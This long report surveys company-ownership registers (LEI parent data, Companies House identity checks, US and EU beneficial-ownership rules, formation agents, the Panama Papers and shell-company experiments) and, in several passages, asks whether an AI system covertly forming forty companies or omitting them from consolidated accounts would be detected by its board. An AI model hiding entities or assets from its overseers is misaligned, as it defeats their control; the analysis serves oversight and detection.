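An entity that gives "non-public" as its reason is declining to disclose information about its parent. In March 2022 this reason replaced five older ones, including a legal ban on disclosure, possible harm to the company or its parent, and the parent's refusal to consent. Outsiders could once distinguish a company legally barred from disclosure from one whose parent had refused consent, but the two records now look the same. The 2016 policy let an entity claim possible harm by its own declaration, and an entity can still obtain and renew a code without revealing non-public information.

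The entity with the code 254900ASUEZVFL3JHZ84 gave "natural persons" as its reason for not naming a parent company. Open Ownership's *GLEIF (2024-08-16)* (2024) converts LEI data into a format designed for naming beneficial owners. The converted data have a placeholder for an unknown person in place of this entity's owner. The name would have to come from another source, perhaps a national register of owners.

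The same dataset contains about 2.7 million placeholders for unknown people and 2.2 million for unknown entities, with separate placeholders for direct and ultimate parents. Refusals and parents without codes are too rare to explain most of the surprisingly high number for entities, so the rest must come from companies that gave "non-consolidating" as their reason. If companies choose their reasons carefully, another organization controls many of those that report no parent.

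### How many parents the public can see

GLEIF's business report shows what entities had reported by the end of June 2026:

| What the entity reports | Direct parent | Ultimate parent |
|---|---|---|
| A parent with an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| A parent without an LEI | 4% | 4% |
| No parent under the definition | 89% | 88% |
| Non-public | 3% | 4% |

About 96 percent of entities give no direct parent that the public can look up, but many of them are family businesses, investment funds or the top companies of their groups, so the figure doesn't measure how many are hiding a parent. A fairer test excludes entities that report no parent. Of the remaining 11 percent, which either have a parent or decline to discuss it, only about a third give a direct parent that the public can look up.

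Kech, GLEIF's chief executive, reports that 99 percent of entities have provided information on their parents. This is consistent with the table because an exception counts as information. Under the definitions in GLEIF (2021), a guide to its monthly statistics, a record with two exceptions and no parent has "complete parent information". The average data quality score, 99.99 out of 100 in August, measures how well records follow the system's rules, so properly completed exceptions do not lower it.

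Some published links are also weakly supported. Issuers look for evidence in audited accounts and regulatory filings, but a small subsidiary may appear in neither, as the American lists show. Issuers have fully confirmed 51 percent of direct-parent links, while 43 percent are based only on information the entity supplied. Automatic checks catch some mistakes, such as two companies that each claim to be the other's parent. Users can challenge records too, and 2,750 of the 3,990 challenges that issuers closed in August led to a change.

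The resulting ownership records are sparse. About two-thirds of the direct parents in the LEI system have just one recorded subsidiary, and only 3,377 have more than five. The OECD's data on just the 500 largest multinationals cover nearly as many subsidiaries as the LEI system links to parents of any size.

### Attempts to fill the gaps

For a time, issuers also collected details of parents that had no LEI and gave each one a provisional identifier, which only members of the oversight committee could use. According to A-Team Insight's *Regulatory Oversight Committee of the LEI Revises Policy on Level 2 Data*, this roughly doubled the information that regulators had on parents. In 2021, when it merged the opt-outs, the committee also ended this scheme because it judged that removing duplicates and other errors would cost more than the information was worth. It wanted issuers to concentrate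 on checking what LEI holders reported. The change did not affect what the public could see, but it made parents without an LEI harder for regulators to find.

In 2026 the Regulatory Oversight Committee and GLEIF returned to the subject with their *User Survey on Level 2 Data*. They asked organizations how they used the links between parents, funds and branches, to inform possible changes in the data's coverage and quality. Manolova (2026) reports in *Transforming Data into Opportunities* that about 70 percent of respondents used the data and nearly 85 percent thought it was of good quality.

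These results probably make the data look better than it is. GLEIF sought respondents through a post on its own blog, *Why Knowing "Who Owns Whom" Matters More Than Ever* (Rowley, 2026), and people who read that blog are likely to find the data useful already. Users can also judge the links they see more easily than the ones that are missing.

GLEIF's other approach is to have AI read annual reports. A language model lists possible subsidiaries, then checks for names it has missed or included by mistake. Its final list gives countries and page references, and staff can compare it with one made by hand. *Transforming Data into Opportunities* (Manolova, 2025) describes a pilot in which the model found about as many subsidiaries as human readers did, often including some they had overlooked. By June 2026, GLEIF was using the method between annual renewals to confirm or update links between parents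 and subsidiaries. It had also refined the model's instructions using reports with known answers, after which a small, cheap model did better than a larger one.

This should help most where a company has published its subsidiaries but the LEI database is out of date. The model cannot extract a subsidiary that the annual report omits, and any subsidiary it finds still needs an LEI before the database can link it to its parent. For human owners, GLEIF is working with Open Ownership and OpenSanctions, which compiles sanctions data, to connect LEI records to information on beneficial owners.

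### Whether a burst of new companies would show up

Most small companies never need an LEI. A company that rents computing power and pays its bills from a bank account can usually operate without one, so an AI system could form forty such companies without any of them appearing in the LEI database.

If the forty companies trade securities or derivatives, however, many countries would require each of them to have a code. Their Level 1 records would then contain clues, whatever the companies reported about their parents. Each record would include a registered address, and about three-quarters of the company records in Open Ownership's dataset also include a founding date. A search could pick out forty companies formed at one address in the same month.

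That search would also pick out many ordinary financial structures. Fund managers often divide an umbrella fund into sub-funds, each with its own investors and assets, and the database contains more than 70,000 links of this kind. A manager launching a new range of funds might look much like an AI system spreading its assets.

Counting new codes instead of founding dates would make matters worse. The number of Indian entities with LEIs rose by 7.1 percent in the second quarter of 2026 after the central bank's order. Numbers in Latvia and Lithuania rose because of an EU law on financial firms' computer systems, and GLEIF attributes growth in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates mainly to the efforts of local issuers. Many of the entities that received codes in these countries could have existed for years.

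A board could look for companies it had never approved by searching the database for every entity that reports the board's company as a parent. But the search depends on the group's consolidated accounts. If the AI systems that kept those accounts left out a new company, that company could report that nobody consolidated it. An issuer checking this claim against the audited accounts would find no mention of the company and no obvious reason to doubt the claim.

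## Companies House: how far a national company register checks what it records

Issuers of Legal Entity Identifiers check a company's name and address against a company register. Until 2024 Companies House, which keeps the British register, hardly checked those details. Its staff confirmed that an application was complete and then published what the applicant had written. A 2023 law changed this, and since November 2025 the directors and controlling owners of British companies have had to prove who they are. During the same years the United States stopped asking its own companies who owned them, and the EU limited who could look at its ownership registers.

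### What a company must file

To form a company, the founders must give its name and type, its first shareholders, its directors, its line of business, the people who will control it and the address of its registered office, where official letters go. *Companies House is a giant fraud robot* (2023), by the British think tank Tax Policy Associates, points out that the Companies Act 2006 required no proof of identity or of the company's right to use the address. If the application was complete, the registrar had to accept it, however suspicious it looked.

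To stay on the register, a company must file accounts every year, along with a confirmation statement declaring that its details are up to date. The accounts may reveal little, because small companies can leave out their profit and loss account, and a company that dissolves within a year of its formation never has to file any. They may also be false. Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026) describes five companies with shared addresses and directors that claimed turnover of up to £642 million. They had no genuine business and had named firms as their auditors without those firms' knowledge. The High Court has since shut all five down.

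Tax Policy Associates traces the no-questions approach back to 1856 and argues that it worked tolerably well while forming a company was slow and complicated. Online filing, which began in 2001, removed that obstacle. By 2023 an online application cost £12 and founders were forming about 750,000 companies a year. In a single year about 10,000 people had to ask Companies House to correct the records of companies that had wrongly used their home or business address.

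The register's website carried a notice that Companies House did not verify filings, but many users missed it. For *Getting Companies House in order*, published shortly before the law changed, the consumer group Which? surveyed more than 1,400 of its members. Twenty-nine percent believed that staff checked directors' identity documents.

### Testing the ownership data

Since 2016 companies have also had to name their "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners. According to Companies House's *Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)* (2026), these include anyone who holds more than 25 percent of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions. The public can search the entries free of charge or download them all. Open Ownership's *Insights from the United Kingdom's People with Significant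 Control register* explains that the entries give shares and votes only in bands, such as 25 to 50 percent.

If Solar, in the imaginary group, were a British company, these rules would reveal Vega's 40 percent stake, which the LEI database would not show. If her shell company were foreign and unlisted, Solar would have to name Vega herself instead of the shell. If the shell were British, Solar could name it, but the shell should then name Vega in its own entry. Vega would not have to be named if she had only a 20 percent stake and no other influence.

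Global Witness, an anti-corruption campaign group, tested the ownership data in 2018. Working with volunteers from DataKind UK, it analysed more than 10 million corporate records and compared them with other data, such as lists of politicians and disqualified directors. Most companies seemed to find the rules easy. About 87 percent named at least one controller, and the average company had 1.13. But the researchers also found thousands of entries that broke the rules or looked suspicious. Global Witness' *UK faces serious corruption and money laundering risks* repeated the counts a year later:

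| What the companies' entries show | March 2018 | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| No controller at all | 335,010 | 336,224 |
| A foreign company that probably does not qualify | 10,150 | 8,872 |
| A controller who controls more than 100 companies | over 9,000 | 6,711 |
| A circle of companies that control one another | 328 | 487 |

The largest category is the hardest to interpret, because a company with five equal shareholders can truthfully declare that it has no controller. Other companies declare this by mistake. Jeremy Hunt, then the health secretary, and his wife each held more than 25 percent of a company whose formation papers declared no controller. His spokesman blamed an accountant's error.

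Such declarations are better evidence of a problem when many companies at one address make them. At addresses with more than 100 companies, an average of 3 percent declared no controller. At one business centre in Leeds, 95 percent of 1,157 companies did, and a man with two convictions for fraud and tax evasion directed 761 of them. A company that declares no controller can also obscure who owns other companies. Global Witness found a further 46,042 companies whose chain of control ended at such a company.

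Even without checks, the duty to name controllers may have put some people off. Scottish limited partnerships, which had featured in several money-laundering scandals, came under the rules in June 2017. By the last quarter of that year, new registrations were 80 percent below their peak at the end of 2015. Global Witness credits the new duty, but part of the fall may have happened before the rules applied.

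Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) gives a figure about five times Global Witness's 2018 count of companies that name a foreign company as their controller. The two used different methods, so the difference doesn't measure growth in the practice. Global Witness counted only foreign companies from countries without a qualifying stock exchange. Tax Policy Associates started with foreign companies from anywhere, tried to remove the listed ones, and included British companies that had since dissolved. Tax Policy Associates first counted 65,000, then cut the figure after readers pointed out errors.

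The think tank believes that most of the 50,000 entries break the law, though many of the people responsible don't know it. A company secretary who commented on the article had corrected such entries made by lawyers at large firms, and noted that Companies House's system accepted them. Prosecutors brought 43 cases over the ownership rules in 2016 and none in 2022.

In *Insights from the UK's People with Significant Control register*, Jofre and Knobel (2025) later studied 6.1 million entities and found that about 20 percent declared no individual owner. Some of these would be subsidiaries that had lawfully named a British parent company. Other entries could not be right. One entity listed 41 people as each holding between 25 and 50 percent of the votes, which would add up to at least 1,025 percent.

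All of these studies looked for missing, unusual or impossible entries, so they would miss the most careful lies. A company that falsely named its owner's cousin as its only controller, for example, would have passed every test. The counts therefore do not give an error rate for the register.

### Power to question and remove

The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 came into force in stages, according to Companies House's timetable, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act* (updated August 2026). Since March 4, 2024, staff have been able to query a filing and reject it if they suspect that it is wrong or fraudulent. They can also remove more of the false information already on the register without a court order. From the same date, every company has needed an email address for official use and an "appropriate" registered office, which cannot be a PO box. Founders must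 also declare that the company's activities will be lawful, but this is unlikely to deter a criminal.

When a company misuses somebody's address, Companies House replaces that address with its own and strikes the company off if it does not supply a proper one. Companies House's *Then and now* (2025) reported that staff had removed 82,600 registered office addresses by that October. By the end of March 2026 the total was 151,000, equivalent to nearly 3 percent of the companies on the register. Staff had also removed 119,000 officers' addresses and 95,200 controllers' addresses, and redacted 77,900 formation documents that used personal data without consent.

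Unrelated companies whose false addresses were replaced now share a genuine address at the registrar's office. An entity graph that links companies by address could therefore wrongly show them as one very large group.

Since March 2025 Companies House has also had a faster way to strike off companies whose founders registered them on a false basis, and 920 companies entered this process in the year to March 2026. In the same year, Companies House referred 231 cases to the Insolvency Service, which investigates company misconduct, or shared intelligence on them. The referrals led to 19 investigations, and the courts wound up five active companies. These numbers are small compared with the 151,000 bad addresses. Removing an address takes much less evidence than closing a company, so the register can become tidier while few offenders face consequences.

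### Identity checks and who has complied

A director or controller can prove their identity online through GOV.UK One Login, the government's login service, or through an authorized agent, such as an accountant. They receive a personal code, which they use to confirm each of their roles.

Since November 18, 2025, directors have had to verify their identities before their company can be formed. New controllers have 14 days to do so. Existing directors had to verify by their company's next confirmation statement, which spread the deadlines over the year to November 17, 2026.

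Geary's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026) cites official figures showing that only 55 percent of directors and 42 percent of controllers had confirmed a verified identity by the end of June. Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that by November about 90 percent of live companies had complied, and the checks had led to more than 75,000 corrections to personal data.

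Salvador (2026), in *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments*, gives the exact share on November 11 as 88.1 percent. Another 11.4 percent were "on a route towards compliance or enforcement", which would be more than 600,000 companies on a register of about 5.5 million. These figures are based on companies' confirmation statements, but some controllers have separate deadlines, so the figures may overstate how many controllers have verified their identities. Companies House wants every company to have complied, or to be on such a route, by the end of March 2027. It also plans to mark overdue cases on the public register but has not set a date.

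The new rules changed the register before the courts had punished anyone. In the week before they took effect, companies replaced 18,500 directors or updated their details, 68 percent more than at the same time in 2024. Changes to controllers rose by 62 percent that week and by 96 percent in the following fortnight. Applications to close companies were up 24 percent over the next four months or so. Some people were presumably updating old records and others leaving before they had to show identification, but the totals don't distinguish between them. A group that suddenly changed directors and closed subsidiaries that winter might have looked alarmed when it was only reacting to the deadline.

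Critics mostly complain about weak enforcement. Spotlight on Corruption's *Fixing Companies House's identity crisis demands strong enforcement* (2026) reports, based on a freedom of information request, that Companies House had sent 983,000 non-compliance letters by May, when 183,000 controllers were in default. The largest fine Companies House can impose is £2,000.

So far the courts have imposed lighter penalties than that. The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced its first three convictions in September, with fines of £80, £166 and £307 before costs. Two of the directors had verified late, and the third had verified himself but let an unverified colleague go on acting. None of them appears to have been hiding. Directors also face prosecution for other filing failures. Young (2026), in *360 directors convicted of filing offences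 in three months, Companies House says*, reports 360 convictions and 23 disqualifications for the first quarter of 2026.

A company cannot submit its confirmation statement until every director has a code, so people who are hiding might stop filing. *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought*, by the software firm Shareflo, counted 52,397 companies that were well overdue on September 1, 2026, and had not been similarly late a year earlier. Of these, 13,401 had caught up by September 19. Of the rest, 33,675 had at least one director with no sign of a verified identity anywhere on the register.

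Shareflo suspects that many of these directors cannot prove who they are. That is possible, but the record would look the same if the business had been abandoned or the director had ignored letters. A quarter of the late companies caught up in less than three weeks, which suggests that simple lateness explains many of the cases.

The scheme also has gaps. Spotlight on Corruption notes that the government has set no date for covering limited partnerships, companies that act as directors, or the officers of companies that control other companies. People who submit documents will not have to verify their own identities until November 2027 at the earliest. In March 2026, Tax Policy Associates reported a flaw in the Companies House website that exposed the data of five million directors and made it possible to hijack companies.

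### The United States and the EU

The United States nearly had its own ownership database, though not a public one. The Corporate Transparency Act, which became law in January 2021, required tens of millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Reporting began in January 2024. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) describes the final rule that made the exemption permanent on August 14, 2026.

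Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the United States must still report their owners, and only those owners who are not American. FinCEN is also deleting the information Americans had already submitted. In Reuters' *Trump administration finalizes ownership reporting exemption for US firms* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends the change, saying it relieves millions of law-abiding owners without compromising national security.

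The remaining rule is easy to avoid. A foreigner whose Panamanian company registers in Delaware may have to report, but not if they form a new company there instead. Federal investigators therefore face roughly the same gaps in state records that LoPucki described in 2018.

EU countries still keep registers of beneficial owners, but many have closed them to the general public. A 2018 directive required every member state to let anyone look up a company's beneficial owners. The Court of Justice struck down that requirement in November 2022, in two cases from Luxembourg, as a serious and disproportionate interference with owners' privacy. Luxembourg and the Netherlands closed their registers to the public within days.

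The court accepted that journalists and campaigners against money laundering had a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive gave a right of access to them and to others, including academics who study the subject and people about to do business with a company. Member states had until July 10, 2026, to put these access rules into national law. Tax inspectors and police have access without showing a legitimate interest.

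This may be enough for a reporter who already suspects a particular company, but it is less useful to someone looking for patterns. Global Witness found its circles of companies by downloading the whole British register, and it could hardly have found them by looking up one company at a time.

### What a verified name proves

If Vega has verified her identity as a British director, the register is good evidence that she exists. It is also fair evidence that she agreed to the role, because somebody had to use her personal code. But it is not evidence that she makes the company's decisions.

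Tax Policy Associates predicted in 2023 that the Act would not stop people from hiring stand-in directors. It reproduced an advertisement offering £450 a time to people with a passport or driving licence and proof of address. Anyone who accepts such an offer can pass the identity check without lying, because the check does not cover whose instructions they will follow.

Verifying a person's identity also doesn't show that the person controls the company. The think tank gives the hypothetical example of an oligarch whose personal chef holds the shares in his company. The company should name the oligarch as its controller. If it names the chef instead, the chef can verify his identity with a genuine passport, and the entry will still be false.

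Sometimes Companies House relies on an agent's honesty even to establish that a person exists. Agents had verified 783,000 people by March 2026. By then Companies House had suspended 74 agents and removed another 56, and its intelligence assessment lists complicity by agents among the common forms of abuse.

The checks still make some schemes harder. Spotlight on Corruption mentions past directors called Jesus Christ and Darth Vader, and an invented director would now need convincing documents. British companies must have at least one human director, so an AI system setting up forty companies would need a person willing to verify their identity. That person could use one code for all forty, but Companies House could then connect the companies. In 2018 Global Witness struggled to link companies by their controllers because the public data had no unique identifier for each person.

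Investigators would then have a real person to question about who had hired them, but the organization's board would still need to know which name to search for. If the AI system formed the forty companies in Delaware, FinCEN would have no owner's name for any of them, so investigators would have to start with whoever filed the papers.

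## Formations House and Mossack Fonseca: companies created in bulk

The person who files a new company's papers often has no other connection with it. Company formation agents create companies for other people, sometimes by the tens of thousands, and can provide each one with an address and a director. Internal files leaked from two of these agents, Formations House in London and Mossack Fonseca in Panama, which let reporters compare the public records of many companies with what the agents knew about them.

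### What an agent sells

In Britain, company formation agents mainly sell convenience. According to *What Is a Company Formation Agent?* (2021), an explainer from OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, agents charged as little as £9.99 for a simple registration and around £100 for a full package. The full package could give a customer abroad a London address, a bank account and somebody to answer the telephone.

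A customer who wants a company with an older formation date can get a shelf company, which an agent forms in advance and leaves dormant until someone buys it. Michael West Media's *29Leaks shows need for reforms on creating companies* describes 499 "readymade" companies on Formations House's website. Designware Ltd, formed in June 2018, cost £99, while City of London Bank Ltd, formed in February 2002, cost £75,000.

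Agents also supply nominees. Suppose Vega, in the imaginary group, wants to keep her name off her shell company's papers. For a yearly fee, the agent names one of its own staff as director and another as shareholder. Private documents then return control to Vega. The nominee shareholder signs a declaration of trust, which states that the shares are held for her. The company grants her a power of attorney to run its bank account and sign its contracts. She may also keep a signed but undated letter of resignation from the director, in case they fall out.

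In many places the nominee can itself be a company. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists reports in *The dummy company at the heart of Deutsche Bank money laundering probe* that nominee services are legal, widespread and cost a few hundred dollars a year, and that some customers only want to avoid publicity.

Owners form an offshore company in a place where they neither live nor do business. More than 40 percent of these companies are in the British Virgin Islands, according to Raconteur's *Cracking the shell companies*. Typically, the owner's bank or lawyer at home orders the company from a licensed agent on the islands. The agent checks that the name is free, collects proof of the owner's identity and files the company's constitution with the registrar, who issues a certificate of incorporation. The agent's office becomes the company's registered address. The company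 then appoints its directors, issues shares and opens a bank account, often in another country. It must pay annual fees to stay on the register.

Collecting identity papers can be the slowest part of forming a company. ICIJ (2016) reports that in 2014, during the fighting in eastern Ukraine, President Petro Poroshenko's representatives were looking for one of his household bills to complete the papers for a company in the islands. Prices vary widely. Raconteur found one provider charging $569 for the first year and another charging an average of $5,950, which included help with a bank account.

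### Formations House

Formations House claimed to have created about 400,000 companies around the world. Cowdock (2019), writing for the campaign group Transparency International UK, says this work began in 2001, which would mean about 60 companies a day. For years the firm's address was 29 Harley Street, a terraced house in an expensive part of London, while staff in Pakistan ran the back office.

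The anti-secrecy group Distributed Denial of Secrets obtained 131 gigabytes of Formations House's data and shared it with reporters. OCCRP's *About the Data* (2019) lists 880,000 emails, about 15,000 documents and parts of a customer database. The database linked people to the companies they had set up, which a public register cannot do when the customer has used a nominee. The firm's owner, Charlotte Pawar, said the data had been reported stolen.

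Formations House's customers included a Swedish Hells Angels boss, an Iranian state oil company and a car-smuggling ring that cost Slovenian and Croatian taxpayers millions, according to OCCRP's *#29LEAKS* (2019). Reporters chose these cases because they were newsworthy, so they are weak evidence of what the firm's typical customer was like.

Formations House also sold companies that may not legally exist. Its founder, Nadeem Khan, made a deal with Gambia's dictator. The firm then ran its own registration system and licensed hundreds of Gambian companies without the local authorities' knowledge. Some of these companies posed as banks. The Gambian government says the offshore zone where they were supposedly based never existed. An entity graph built from the firm's certificates would still include all of them.

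In a reply printed in OCCRP's *A Vehicle for Fraud*, Pawar said the firm made the checks the law required, and more than Companies House made on people who applied directly. Companies House was a low standard, because it checked almost nothing at the time. She also said that formation agents have no control over what companies do once formed. Cowdock considered the firm typical of wider failings in the industry rather than a single "bad apple".

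### Mossack Fonseca and the Panama Papers

The law firm Mossack Fonseca dealt mainly with other professionals. Carvajal, Cabra and colleagues, in *Explore the Panama Papers Key Figures*, count more than 14,000 banks, law firms and other intermediaries that worked with it. HSBC and its affiliates created more than 2,300 companies through the firm, and UBS more than 1,100.

An anonymous source sent Mossack Fonseca's files to the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. According to the newspaper's account in Artepolítica's *About the Panama Papers*, the source wanted no money, only some security measures. The newspaper shared the files with ICIJ, and more than 370 journalists from 76 countries worked on them. They published the first stories, known as the Panama Papers, in April 2016.

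The 11.5 million records covered 214,488 entities in 21 jurisdictions. The American broadcaster VOA reports 113,648 in the British Virgin Islands and 48,360 in Panama. These figures include almost all the entities the firm had formed since 1977. The number of its active companies peaked in 2009 at just under 82,000, according to ICIJ's *The growth*.

ICIJ found offshore holdings belonging to 12 current and former world leaders and 128 other politicians and officials. The files also included at least 33 people and companies on American blacklists. Iceland's prime minister resigned after reporters revealed that he and his wife had secretly held bonds in failed Icelandic banks through an offshore company. The actor Jackie Chan had at least six companies, and ICIJ found no evidence that he had used them improperly.

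Some of the most elaborate schemes to hide money used very few companies. In February 2011 a company in the British Virgin Islands lent $200 million to a company in Cyprus. The next day the lender sold the right to collect the payments for $1 to another company, which resold it for $1 to a Panamanian company controlled, at least on paper, by an old friend of Vladimir Putin. These four companies made the money almost untraceable, whereas the claim about AI-run organizations predicts that many companies will be created in a short time.

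The firm could also change who controlled a company. In the 1980s it set up Feberion Inc., which the files link to a man who laundered money from a London gold robbery. When British police obtained the two certificates that controlled Feberion, the firm arranged for the company to issue 98 new shares. If each certificate represented one share, the police's stake fell from 100 percent to 2 percent. The firm called allegations that it had protected the robbers' money "entirely false".

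Mossack Fonseca often did not know who owned the companies it created. In 2015 an internal audit found that the firm knew the real owners of 204 of the 14,086 companies it had formed in the Seychelles. A second leak, described in ICIJ's *New Panama Papers Leak Reveals Firm's Chaotic Scramble to Identify Clients*, shows that two months after the firm discovered the breach in March 2016, it still could not identify the owners of more than 70 percent of its 28,500 active companies in the British Virgin Islands, or 75 percent of the 10,500 in Panama.

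The firm's lawyer said its clients were the intermediaries, and it always knew what it was required to know about owners. But sometimes even the intermediaries did not know who the owners were. A Swiss adviser responsible for 80 companies wrote in 2017 that she could no longer find her client. Police who demanded the ownership records from the agent might therefore have found none.

Mossack Fonseca closed in 2018. A Panamanian court acquitted the defendants of money laundering in June 2024, and an appeal court upheld the decision in August 2026. Newsroom Panama's *The Closure of the Lava Jato and Panama Papers Cases* (2026) reports that the judges found the prosecution's evidence insufficient. Panamá América's *Justicia panameña confirma absolución en caso 'Panama Papers' y Lava Jato* (2026) reports that investigators had not properly documented how they handled the evidence. In Crítica's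 *Panama Papers* (2026), the lawyer Alejandro Pérez stresses the ruling's point that forming and selling companies is not in itself a crime. The acquittals do not establish that the firm's customers used their companies lawfully.

### Asking 3,773 providers for a company

Both leaks came from firms that had attracted suspicion, so the experiment LoPucki cited gives a better idea of how ordinary agents behave. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as 21 invented consultants and sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 providers in 182 countries. Each consultant wanted a company and confidentiality, and most asked which identity papers the provider would need. The researchers did not buy any companies.

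The researchers counted a provider as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of an official photo ID. Almost half the replies did not meet that standard, including the 22 percent that asked for no documents.

The researchers varied the emails at random, so that differences in the replies would be due to the wording. The ordinary customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan and worked in government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer came from a country such as Yemen or Lebanon and worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. The table gives the share of all emails, including unanswered ones, that led to an offer requiring no identity papers.

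| Type of email | International sample | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 8.7% | 11.1% |
| Corruption risk | 8.9% | 10.1% |
| Terrorism risk | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| Mentions the international rule | 9.0% | 9.8% |
| Mentions penalties or the tax authority | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Offers extra money for confidentiality | 6.0% | Not tested |

Only the terrorism risk made a clear difference in both samples. In the United States, mentioning the Internal Revenue Service also helped.

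In the corruption test, 15 percent of providers asked the risky customer for certified papers, compared with 19 percent for the ordinary customer, a result the report describes as worse than indifference. But fewer providers answered the risky customer, and among those that answered, about a third asked for certified papers in both cases. When the customer offered extra money, fewer providers asked for certified papers, but fewer also offered to form a company without any, though the second change could have been chance.

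About half the international emails and more than three-quarters of the American ones got no answer. Some providers might have stayed silent out of caution, so the researchers sent a harmless enquiry to those that had never replied. More than 90 percent of them did not answer that either.

Providers in tax havens were the most likely to require papers. A customer would have had to approach about 25 of them, on average, to find one that required none, compared with 12 in developing countries and eight in rich ones. The experiment tested what providers asked of customers who wrote to them directly. Mossack Fonseca mostly relied on intermediaries to know the owners, which may explain why its records were missing even though tax haven providers were the strictest in the experiment.

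*Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, used data from 1,639 firms in 176 countries and also found that firms in rich countries complied less. The study appears to draw on the same experiment, so it is not independent confirmation.

A true repeat followed in 2020 and 2021, with about 5,400 new requests. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that offers requiring no documents rose from 8.7 to 10 percent of all requests, while requests for certified documents fell from 9.7 to 5.6 percent. Outright refusals also rose. The researchers treat the decline as tentative because they used a new list of providers and some of the old firms had closed. Still, it is hard to argue that a decade of new rules, which did not yet include Britain's identity checks, had improved matters.

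A shell company is more useful with a bank account. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) describe an experiment in which they formed real shell companies and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. They formed 12 companies in places including the Seychelles and Papua New Guinea, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). The banks treated companies that looked like obvious corruption or terrorism risks almost the same as those that looked harmless.

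### Warning signs in the register

Investigators searching a company register for hidden structures look for patterns that formation agents tend to leave, but many lawful businesses leave them too.

**Thousands of companies at one address.** In 2012 a two-storey office building at 1209 North Orange Street in Wilmington, Delaware, was the legal address of 285,000 businesses, according to Atlas Obscura's *Corporation Trust Center*. They included Google, Apple and Walmart. Delaware had just over 945,000 active entities at the end of 2011, so roughly 30 percent of them used this building. Every Delaware entity needs an agent with an address in the state, so many companies share a large agent's address. The Leeds business centre that Global Witness identified was suspicious because nearly all its companies declared no controller, not because it was crowded.

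Leticia Montoya, a clerk at Mossack Fonseca, appeared in the records of 10,967 companies in Panama's register, according to Panamá América's *Mossack y Fonseca another international scandal*. The firm reportedly charged $150 a year per company for nominee directors. In Panamá América's *Mossack Fonseca*, the lawyer Italo Antinori estimates that her name brought in $1.5 million a year. Nobody can run that many companies, so this is strong evidence that other people made the decisions. It is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing, because special purpose entities also often take their directors from a service firm, and the same few people may sit on hundreds of boards.

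A lessor buying forty aircraft forms a batch of companies, and so does an agent building up a stock of shelf companies to sell. However, an AI system that bought forty shelf companies of different ages would cause no burst of formations. The register would instead show forty changes of director or shareholder, or fewer if the agent's nominees stayed in place.

Dates in a company's private records are even less reliable. Mossack Fonseca staff once discussed charging $8.75 for each month they backdated a document. After one of its nominees admitted money laundering, the firm told its offices to replace him at 30 companies and make some of the changes look a decade old. The firm called backdating an accepted practice in the industry.

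Near-identical company names are common in ordinary groups, including Google's. They might expose a careless fraudster who numbered his companies, but someone hiding a group has good reason to choose unrelated names, and shelf companies already have unrelated names when they are sold.

**Early dissolution.** ICIJ found that offshore companies are normally active for only a short time. Owners rarely close them formally and often just stop paying the fees, after which the registrar strikes the company off. Onshore companies also disappear in large numbers. Companies House's *Incorporated companies in the UK* recorded 234,373 dissolutions and 215,982 new companies between July and September 2025. The dissolved companies were of all ages, so these figures do not show how often companies normally close early.

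A shared address, a shared director and founding dates close together can all come from using the same agent. An investigator who counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will overstate how suspicious a company is.

### How many new companies make a burst

Whether forty new companies stand out depends on how many others appear at the same time.

| Register | Period | New entities | Total at the end |
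|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware | 2011 | 133,297 | Over 945,000 |
| Delaware | 2023 | 298,165 | Over 2 million |
| Delaware | 2024 | 289,810 | Over 2.1 million |
| Delaware | 2025 | 334,461 | Over 2.28 million |
| United Kingdom | April 2025 to March 2026 | About 815,000 | 5,479,045 |

The 2011 figures come from the Delaware Department of State's *Secretary of State Releases 2011 Corporations Annual Report* (2012). The 2023 figures come from the Delaware Division of Corporations, and the later ones from its *2024 Annual Report* and *2025 Annual Report*. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reports that the state's total grew by only about 130,000 in 2025, so some 200,000 entities must have left the register that year. Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells compliance services, counts 5.48 million formations across the United States in 2025.

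The British total combines four quarters. Companies House (2025) counted 209,798 new companies from April to June 2025, and another 215,982 were formed from July to September. It reported a fall to about 185,000 in the last quarter of the year and a recovery to 204,612 in the first quarter of 2026. It advises readers to consider that identity checks became compulsory in November 2025 and that fees rose in February 2026. The fall coincided with the introduction of the identity checks, though seasonal variation may also have contributed.

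At these rates, Britain gains forty companies about every 26 minutes and Delaware about every hour, so a burst of forty would not show up in national totals. It would stand out only against the history of a single group, for example if Parent normally forms two companies a year. To notice it, an outsider would first have to know that the forty belonged to Parent, and the only record connecting them might be a customer account in an agent's private files.

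## Matching company names across registers: the subsidiaries in SEC filings

To map a corporate group, an outsider usually has to combine several sources and decide which records describe the same company, a task called record linkage or entity resolution. This is easy when both records give the same identification number, but American subsidiary lists give only names and places. Mistakes change the group's apparent size, because a missed match counts one company as two and a false match can add unrelated companies.

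### Why no number works everywhere

Every company register issues its own numbers. Open Ownership's *Using reliable identifiers for corporate vehicles in beneficial ownership data* gives the example of CNC Engineering Company, whose Nigerian number is RC-671630. A charity in South Africa could have the same number. A company that registers to do business in a second country may get a second number there, although it is still one legal entity.

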